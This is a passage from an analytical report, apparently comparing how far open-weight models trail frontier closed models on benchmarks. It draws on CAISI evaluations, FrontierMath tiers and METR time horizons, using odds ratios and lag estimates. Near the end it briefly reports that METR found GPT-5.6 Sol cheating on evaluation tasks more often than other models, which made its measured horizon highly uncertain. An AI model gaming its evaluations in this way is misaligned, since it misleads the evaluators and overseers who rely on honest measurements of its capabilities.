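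FrontierScience may be a test of this mixed kind. Across the May and July evaluations, seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Z.ai all scored between 72% and 83% on it. Scores would cluster like this if most of its questions were easy for all seven and most of the rest were too hard for all seven or had faulty answer keys. The same models scored between 41% and 80% on PortBench. So the small gap on FrontierScience and the large one on PortBench do not prove that V4 Pro is nearly as good as the leading models at science but unusually weak at programming. CAISI's tables give only the average for each test, which is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

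### The same pattern in a small American model

GPT-5.4 mini is a small OpenAI model, so its weaknesses cannot come from being Chinese or open-weight. In May, CAISI gave it 749 points, close to V4 Pro's 800. It scored 74% on FrontierScience, the same as V4 Pro, and 73% on SWE-bench Verified, 1 point lower than V4 Pro. It scored 41% on PortBench and 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, falling behind GPT-5.5 on the same tests as V4 Pro did and by nearly the same amounts.

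The next table adds GLM-5.2 and a second frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic limited Mythos Preview's release so that trusted cyber defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar. Each entry is the frontier model's odds of success divided by the trailing model's.

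| Test | GPT-5.5 over DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 over GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview over GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| PortBench | about 4.5 | about 5.1 | about 5.0 | about 5.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

The ratio is small on FrontierScience and large on PortBench, whichever models one compares. On the two tests in between, it depends on the choice of frontier model. Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) and a little worse at the hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond), so the gap measured against Mythos Preview is as large on the first test as on the second.

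The tests that separate V4 Pro from the frontier also separate two leading closed American models. In May, Opus 4.6 was 2 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 7 behind on FrontierScience, but 16 behind on ARC-AGI-2, 18 on PortBench and 25 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. This would be expected if these tests are more sensitive to differences in ability than the others. If that is the main reason for the pattern, trailing models are less able overall rather than especially weak on these tests.

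V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini varies by test in a way that hints at tuning. It led by 7 points on the mock AIME, 4 on another high-school mathematics test and 3 on GPQA-Diamond, all of which are public. It led by 1 to 3 points on the two programming tests and had no lead on the hacking exercises. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro harder on the kinds of question in well-known public tests, or the model may just be better at mathematics. The differences are too small to tell which.

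The same unevenness appeared in late 2025, before V4 Pro existed, when CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model was within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and slightly ahead on one mathematics test. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%, an odds ratio of about 4.2.

### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Its overall level matched that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. V4 Pro's lag was eight months, but the two suites differed, so the shorter lag may not reflect progress. The July results replace ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, with ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on software.

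The open-weight models did not improve on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% (standard error 4.5 points) and V4 Pro scored 43.8% (standard error 5.4 points). GLM-5.2's clearest gain was on the hacking exercises, where it scored 39.3%.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2 more favorably, placing it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but said it was significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in May. The gap looks much smaller on the public SWE-bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, against 79% for Opus 4.6 in May and 87.1% for Opus 4.8.

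### Whether the lag grows too

A rising odds ratio may only mean that the tests separate models more sharply. The evidence for a widening gap would be stronger if V4 Pro were further behind in months on the tests with the largest ratios. CAISI's two evaluations allow a rough check, because V4 Pro had about the same overall ability as GPT-5, and the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking includes GPT-5's scores on four of the tests that V4 Pro later took. V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on all four.

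| Test | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0% | 74% |
| GPQA | 86.9% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (high-school mathematics) | 91.8% | 96% |
| Mock AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 97% |

If V4 Pro beat GPT-5 on these public tests but only matched it overall, it must have trailed GPT-5 elsewhere in the suite, most likely on some of the tests where it was far behind Opus 4.6. Its lag would then be under eight months on the four familiar tests and over eight months on the others.

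The inference depends on how comparable the two sets of scores are, and CAISI obtained them months apart. Changes in budgets or prompts could explain part of V4 Pro's advantage. For example, when CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics raised scores by 5 to 10%.

GLM-5.2, however, lagged by about four months on cyber tests, compared with six overall. CAISI found its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. This shorter lag is compatible with the large odds ratios on the hacking exercises if frontier models were improving especially fast at cyber tasks, because a large odds ratio then corresponds to fewer months.

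### Objections to the method

Other researchers cannot inspect PortBench's tasks or rerun it, so it could favour certain programming languages or a certain style of agent without anyone noticing. Publishing the tasks would remove this problem but would also let developers train on them. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, and July's report explained how the scoring works.

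The eight-month estimate for V4 Pro relies on PortBench but also on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, wrote, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The criticism applies more strongly to GLM-5.2, because CAISI's reply to Z.ai's coding claim relies on PortBench.

Committing to a suite in advance also protects against biased test selection less than it seems to. CAISI could not remove a test after seeing V4 Pro's scores, but it could have chosen tests on which earlier Chinese models had done badly. ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond were not in the December 2025 results table. CAISI did have an innocent reason to replace tests, since models had nearly saturated several of the old ones. The large gap on Cybench in December also suggests that CAISI did not need new tests to find a gap.

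The US government has a stake in the answer as well. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The evaluation responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's duties include securing American leadership in AI. The White House has since become more involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House from CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time of the V4 Pro evaluation.

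CAISI's stake is a reason to look for bias in its choices, and the best evidence against serious bias is agreement with outside evaluators. The WeirdML team found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, close to CAISI's figure for V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, reports that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind on the institute's own cyber tests, in line with CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's average lag, which comes mostly from public tests, is shorter.

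The cost comparison is the most debatable part of the May report. To choose a US model to compare with V4 Pro, CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Screening on public benchmarks favours models that do well on public tests, and a single reference model cannot represent all the American alternatives. CAISI also left out ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run, and PortBench, because its method cannot yet handle partial credit. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it omits the cost of failed attempts and provides little evidence about the hardest tasks.

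CAISI's defence is that it used a stated rule, and the result did not favour the United States. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests, and across all seven it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a US model comparable to an older DeepSeek model cost 35% less on average.

For its July capability tests, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so an ordinary customer might see a smaller gap, or none, on hacking tasks.

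### Later assessments

As of early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI's updates includes no general assessment after GLM-5.2. The later assessments of Chinese models covered cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined Moonshot AI's new model in July, and Fasano and colleagues date CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 to 17 September. CAISI's general results stop just before Kimi K3, which brought open-weight models much closer to the frontier on the Intelligence Index.

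## Mathematics in tiers: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred original mathematics problems, sorted in advance into tiers of difficulty. Because all the problems are mathematics and nearly all are private, the tiers differ mainly in difficulty. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones on every tier and solved almost nothing on the top one. But the top-tier result depends on a single solved problem and fits a constant lag about as well as a growing one.

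### How the problems are made and checked

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Epoch reports Tiers 1 to 3 as one score, so the published results distinguish only two levels of difficulty.

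Mathematicians finished the Tier 4 set at a two-day symposium in 2025. Epoch AI asked each participant to bring a problem that tests a technique from their own research, and to work with colleagues to make it difficult for current AI systems. A panel of judges then assessed the problems in the judges' own fields. If participants made their problems difficult mainly for closed models, which led at the time, Tier 4 would at first have understated the closed models' advantage.

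A model answers by submitting a short Python program that returns a definite object, often a whole number, which a computer can check. It does not have to prove its answer, so a correct one gets full credit even if the model reached it by computation or an inspired guess. Every model can run Python code and has a budget of one million tokens, but it must submit an answer once it has used 660,000.

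### The early 2026 comparison

Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind on Tiers 1 to 3, according to Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*, which relays Epoch's data. Of these models, only DeepSeek-V3.2 solved any Tier 4 problems, getting one of the 48 private ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had solved six and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think five. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, or nine problems, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

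Gemini 3 Pro's odds of success on Tier 4 were 9 to 39 and DeepSeek's were 1 to 47, an odds ratio of about 11. The odds ratio between GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek was 6.7.

DeepSeek's score on the lower tiers is uncertain because Epoch tested the model on only a random sample of 100 problems. Epoch ran it through an outside host, Fireworks, to keep the problems private, and used a sample because Fireworks returned so many errors. A score of 20% on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points. A model about seven months behind should have scored roughly 10% or more, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% in June 2025 despite losing 7% of the problems to server errors.

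The table shows how many of the 48 Tier 4 problems DeepSeek should have solved if the odds ratio between it and Gemini 3 Pro were the same as on Tiers 1 to 3. It covers a range of possible DeepSeek scores on Tiers 1 to 3, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%.

| DeepSeek's assumed score, Tiers 1 to 3 | Odds ratio, Tiers 1 to 3 | Expected Tier 4 solutions | Chance of solving one or none |
|---|---|---|---|
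| 5% | 11.6 | 0.9 | 76% |
| 10% | 5.5 | 1.9 | 42% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.1 | 7% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 6.7 | 1% |

If DeepSeek's true score was near 10%, its one Tier 4 solution is unsurprising and the results show no sign of a widening gap. If its true score was 20% or more, the odds ratio probably grew with difficulty. These percentages are approximate because the calculation treats Gemini's scores as exact and the problems within a tier as equally hard.

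### How little one success in 48 establishes

One success in 48 attempts is compatible with a true success rate from 0.05% to 11% (a 95% interval). The odds ratio against Gemini 3 Pro ranges from roughly 1.3 to 90, which includes all four ratios in the table's second column. The range against GPT-5 Pro includes 1, so that comparison alone doesn't show that GPT-5 Pro was better on Tier 4.

Results also vary between runs. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch's usual setup, for a total of eight different problems. DeepSeek could easily have solved none or three in a second run.

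In January 2026, Epoch found errors in two Tier 4 problems, one of them in its own grading program. Regrading that problem gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. That one correction raised each of these closed models' scores by as much as DeepSeek had scored in total.

That spring, an AI-assisted review found far more errors, flagging fatal ones in about a third of all the problems. Faulty problems limit the score of even a perfect model, which lowers the odds ratio between strong and weak models. For example, suppose a strong model can solve 90% of sound problems and a weak one 50%, an odds ratio of 9. If a third of the problems have wrong answer keys, the two models score 60% and 33%, and the ratio falls to 3. The early 2026 figures may therefore understate the gap on both tiers. Epoch eventually corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of those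 in Tier 4, so errors probably did not distort one tier much more than the other.

### The lag on Tier 4

Grok 4, from xAI, solved one Tier 4 problem in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also solved one in December. The lag at this level was at least five months, and longer if another closed model had solved one before Grok 4. This estimate means little because each model solved only one problem.

GPT-5 Pro came out in August 2025, and by January 2026 no Chinese open-weight model had come close to its score of six problems. The lag at that level is therefore at least five months, but it could turn out to be six months or two years. Because five months is less than the seven measured on the lower tiers, this minimum is no evidence that the lag was longer on Tier 4.

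DeepSeek's one solution is roughly what a constant lag predicts. A model seven months behind in December 2025 should have resembled a closed model from about May 2025. Grok 4, which is slightly newer, solved only one Tier 4 problem, although it lost eight others to network errors and timeouts. The lag can therefore stay constant here while the odds ratio grows, as in the first section's example of a trailing model that behaves like an old frontier model.

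### Scores since June 2026

Epoch AI released a corrected FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, with 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 41 in Tier 4. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in much the same order as before but scored higher across the board. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported 98% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 problems.

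Tier 4 is therefore no longer harder than the lower tiers for the best closed models. Gemini 3 Pro had scored half as high on Tier 4 as on the lower tiers, while Claude Fable 5 did equally well on both. The experts' tiers still reflect how hard the problems are for people, but they no longer predict which ones the frontier models will miss.

The comparison needs a strong open-weight model on the same two tiers, but the obvious candidate, Kimi K3, is missing from Epoch's FrontierMath tables. Moonshot AI announced the model on 16 July 2026, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Without FrontierMath scores, Kimi K3 has no odds ratio or lag on either tier. The months since Fable 5 scored 88% don't count as a lag, because Kimi K3 has not taken the test.

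Even a complete run would detect only a large effect. Suppose an open-weight model solved 70% of Tiers 1 to 3. If its odds ratio against Fable 5 stayed the same, it should solve about 72% of Tier 4. Because Tier 4 has only 41 problems, chance could plausibly explain a shortfall unless the model scored below about 58%.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the original 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that the company has all 300 questions and the solutions to all but 50. It also has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch holds back the other 20. Epoch initially kept this arrangement from many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, and later apologized for communicating poorly. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting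 record with o3* describes a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

If the access helped OpenAI's models, it would raise their scores and make the gap to open-weight models look too large, as the WeirdML team also argued. But OpenAI has solutions to about 83% of the lower-tier problems and only 58% of Tier 4, so any help should be greater on the lower tiers. That would hide a widening gap on harder problems rather than create one.

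The results so far give no sign of such help. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems in at least one of its two runs, including five of the 20 held back from OpenAI. It therefore solved 25% of the held-back problems, compared with 11% of those OpenAI could see. These numbers are small, but a model that had memorized solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI could see. The access also can't explain the scores of Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Fable 5, because Google and Anthropic did not have it. DeepSeek's odds ratio on Tier 4 was larger against Gemini 3 Pro than against GPT-5 Pro.

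### Open problems

With Tier 4 nearly saturated, the harder test is mathematics that nobody has solved, where a model cannot have memorized the solution. Epoch keeps a separate collection of such problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits the first solution, in spring 2026, to two people working with GPT-5.4 Pro. In Epoch's own tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also solved that problem at least some of the time. All four models are closed. However, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch typically tests the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus others at its discretion, so the lack of open-weight solutions is only weak evidence that open-weight models can't solve these problems.

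In September, Epoch added a stricter test built on questions posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered important and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and gets one attempt with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models, all closed. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

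Solving two of 68 problems is not clearly different, statistically, from solving none. The repeat attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It solved three more with larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000 across all attempts. The other four closed models did not show these abilities at the standard budget. An open-weight model that scored zero would have done no worse than Claude Fable 5.1.

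By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the model that produced the proofs was unreleased. The solutions with a named AI source that autumn therefore came from closed models rather than open-weight ones, and most came from models that outsiders could not yet use.

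This is weaker evidence for a widening gap than it looks. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human guidance. An open-weight model might lack the ability, or nobody may have spent enough money trying.

Epoch's test could separate the two explanations, and anyone can run it because its code and problems are public. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro on all 68 problems would cost at most $20,400. The 17 solved problems are less useful for testing newer models, which may have seen the published proofs in training, but 51 were still unsolved at the end of October.

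## Long software tasks: METR's time horizons

Unlike FrontierMath, which sorts problems by how hard experts find them, METR sorts software tasks by how long they take experts. Its results are therefore direct evidence on whether the gap grows with task length. In 2025, the open-weight models that METR tested could handle tasks about a third as long as the best closed models could, and they were seven or eight months behind. It is less clear whether the odds ratio grows on longer tasks, because the answer depends on which curve is fitted to the results, and few comparable measurements exist for 2026.

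### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

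Most of the tasks were attempted by professionals who had about five years' experience on average and no prior knowledge of the code. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. A "one-hour task" is an hour's work for a capable newcomer. People who know the code can be much faster. When METR compared contractors with the maintainers of its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same issues.

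Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve that gives the probability p of success on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from the first section with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.9, a model succeeds on 78% of 15-minute tasks and 22% of four-hour tasks.

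The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

### Open-weight models in 2025

METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 and concluded that DeepSeek's latest models resembled frontier models from late 2024. The strongest, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had a 50% horizon of 31 minutes, close to the 29 minutes that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached seven months earlier. METR spent only about one working day adapting its agent program to each model, so a better setup might have produced longer horizons.

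The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists two more open-weight models for that year, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. Kimi's 50% horizon was about 58 minutes, close to the 56 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out eight months before. Published accounts give Kimi's 80% horizon as either 12 or 15 minutes.

| Open-weight model | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Closed model | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Ratio at 50% |
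|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 31 min | 4 min | o3 (April 2025) | 92 min | 20 min | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 45 min | 7 min | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 min | 27 min | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 58 min | 12 or 15 min | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 173 min | 32 min | 0.34 |

The ratio stayed at about a third while the difference nearly doubled, from 61 to 115 minutes. The ratio held steady partly by luck. Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a horizon of 289 minutes, and Kimi's horizon is only a fifth of that.

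The individual horizons are also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval is 13 to 64 minutes for R1-0528 and 46 to 169 minutes for o3. The ratio between them is probably less uncertain than either horizon, because Kwa and colleagues found that errors are highly correlated between models. For example, a suite with unusually easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon. But *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had just 14 tasks in the key range of lengths, and warns against using them to compare open and closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, solved about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks and none of the two- to four-hour ones, which put its horizon at 59 minutes.

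### Whether the odds ratio grows with length

In METR's formula, a model with time horizon h has odds of (h/t)^β of succeeding on a task of length t. If two models have the same slope β, task length cancels out of their odds ratio, as difficulty did in the first section. By this measure, a trailing model falls further behind on longer tasks only if its slope is steeper.

The horizons in the table imply a slope for each model. With those slopes, the gap in the odds of success narrows on longer tasks for two pairs of models and widens for one. Between 15-minute and eight-hour tasks, the odds ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.3 for o3 against R1-0528, and from 2.9 to 2.0 for GPT-5 against gpt-oss-120b. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max against Kimi K2 Thinking, it rises from 2.3 to 2.8 if Kimi's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, and from 1.9 to 3.8 if that horizon is 15 minutes.

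Much of this is probably noise in the 80% horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, comparing each task's estimated difficulty for AI with how long it takes people. Difficulty generally rises with time, but it hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. The 80% horizons of R1-0528 (4 minutes) and o3 (20 minutes) both fall in that range, so the fivefold difference between them may reflect only a small difference in ability.

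The same reanalysis offers some evidence for a constant odds ratio. A version of the formula with one slope for all models predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures than METR's original version, which has a slope for each model. This does not prove that the slopes are equal, since a simpler formula can predict better just because it is less sensitive to noise. The evidence is also mostly about closed models. When METR moved to the larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because it left out some that had been far from the frontier.

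### When errors multiply

There is good reason to expect the gap to widen with task length anyway. If a task consists of steps that must all succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, its chance of finishing is that per-step chance raised to the power of the number of steps. The table compares a model that gets 99% of steps right with one that gets 95% right.

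| Steps | 99% per step | 95% per step | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 92% | 66% | 26 | 6 |
| 32 | 72% | 19% | 53 | 11 |
| 128 | 28% | 0.1% | 27 | about 270 |

The gap truly widens here, unlike in the first section's examples, where the odds ratio is constant. A short test might barely detect a 4-point difference on a single step, but over a long task it becomes the difference between finishing fairly often and almost never.

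*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this idea to METR's results by assuming that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The model's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. On the early 2025 data, this curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two.

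The two curves give very different estimates for long tasks. On METR's curves, o3 would solve 18% of eight-hour tasks and R1-0528 would solve 14%. With the same 50% horizons but a constant failure rate, o3 would solve about 3% and R1-0528 about one in 40,000. The 50% horizons alone therefore can't show whether R1-0528 is nearly as good as o3 on eight-hour tasks or far worse.

METR's data can help choose between them. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be a quarter to a sixth, and for R1-0528 it is an eighth. Success therefore declines more gradually with task length than Ord's simplest version predicts. Ord suggests this may be because some tasks have a lower failure rate per minute than others. Averaging over such tasks would produce a slower decline even if the failure rate were constant within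 each one.

Repeated runs give stronger evidence against the idea that models fail through random slips. METR reports that on tasks taking 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Most failures at this length therefore come from something in the particular task that the model cannot do.

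Multiplication can still apply to such failures. If each hour of work has some chance of including a step beyond a model's ability, a longer task is more likely to include one, and the success rate falls in the same way. The randomness is then in which tasks are chosen, so retrying the same task doesn't help.

The simple calculation also ignores that models can recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined samples of failed runs and found that repeating a failed action caused 12 of 31 failures by an older GPT-4 but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's o1. We can't tell from METR's published horizons whether trailing models are worse at recovering, which would be another reason for them to fall further behind on long tasks.

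### A constant lag and a growing gap in hours

The gap in hours grows even if trailing models keep pace perfectly. Suppose the frontier's horizon doubles every d months and a trailing model always matches the frontier of L months ago. In L months, the frontier has doubled L/d times, so

trailing horizon = frontier horizon × 2^(-L/d)

METR's latest estimates come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which assessed public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the length of tasks frontier models complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *WeirdML time horizons* independently estimated a doubling time of 4.8 months on its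 own machine-learning tasks, but it relied on language models to guess how long people would need.

| Lag | Ratio, doubling every 4.8 months | Ratio, doubling every 3.6 months | Trailing horizon if the frontier's is 40 hours (3.6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.56 | 0.46 | 19 hours |
| 6 months | 0.42 | 0.31 | 13 hours |
| 8 months | 0.31 | 0.21 | 9 hours |
| 10 months | 0.24 | 0.15 | 6 hours |

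With an eight-month lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a trailing model has a time horizon of about one hour when the frontier's is five, a gap of four hours. Three doublings later, the frontier is at 40 hours and the trailing model is at nine, a gap of 31 hours. The gap in hours has grown, but the trailing model is still eight months behind and its horizon is still 21% of the frontier's.

If both models' curves have a slope of 0.85, about that of GPT-5, the odds ratio between them is 3.7 at every task length, so this growing gap in hours does not count as widening on harder tasks. On 40-hour tasks, the frontier model would succeed half the time and the trailing model 21% of the time, so a model with a nine-hour horizon can still complete some week-long tasks.

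Faster progress does change the odds ratio. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. An eight-month lag corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.42 at the slowest of these rates and 0.15 at the fastest. If a trailing model stays exactly eight months behind an accelerating frontier, its odds of success relative to the frontier model's will therefore keep falling, on short and long tasks alike.

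With a lag of seven or eight months, the 2025 ratio of a third implies a doubling time of four and a half to five months, in line with METR's estimates for those years.

### The few measurements from 2026

METR's update log, which runs to May 2026, lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes models that matter for assessing the risks of autonomous AI. It also has to find a reliable outside host for each open-weight model.

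The frontier has become hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its larger suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

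In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent program. R&D World reports that Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not endorse any of these figures. A ratio between a trailing model's horizon and Sol's would be just as uncertain.

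CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5 overall, and GPT-5's horizon on METR's larger suite is 214 minutes. If V4 Pro also matched GPT-5 on these tasks, a rough estimate for the spring is that its horizon was 30% of Opus 4.6's, much as in 2025. But V4 Pro may have done worse than GPT-5 on long tasks while matching it on average, in which case this estimate is too high.

Floyd's *The marathon gap* gives the most direct comparison of an open-weight model on short and long tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but solved only 13% of SWE-Marathon, whose tasks last several hours, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 26%. Floyd concludes that GLM-5.2 looks like a frontier model on short tasks but solves half as many long ones as the leader.

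The evidence for a widening gap is less clear when the gap is measured in odds. The odds ratio between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 is 2.4 on SWE-Marathon and 2.2 on the much shorter tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI gave the two models 87.1% and 75.3%. A constant odds ratio would produce roughly the results seen on both tests, with GLM-5.2 solving half as many tasks as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon and trailing it by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified. However, different evaluators ran the two tests with different setups, and both ratios concern a single pair of models.

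Longer tests exist, but they are expensive to run. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, requires a model to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch believes this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. One run on a larger program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard has 15 programs, each in two programming languages, and Epoch runs each of the 30 tasks three times.

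The results that Epoch highlights come from closed models, so MirrorCode provides little evidence yet about open-weight ones, but it does show how much a lag can hurt performance on projects of this size. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Epoch found that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30% and managed just the simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. An open-weight model a year behind the frontier should do about as well. The tested models may have seen the original programs in training, but Epoch found that they rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild others that they had memorized.

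### Running a cheaper model several times

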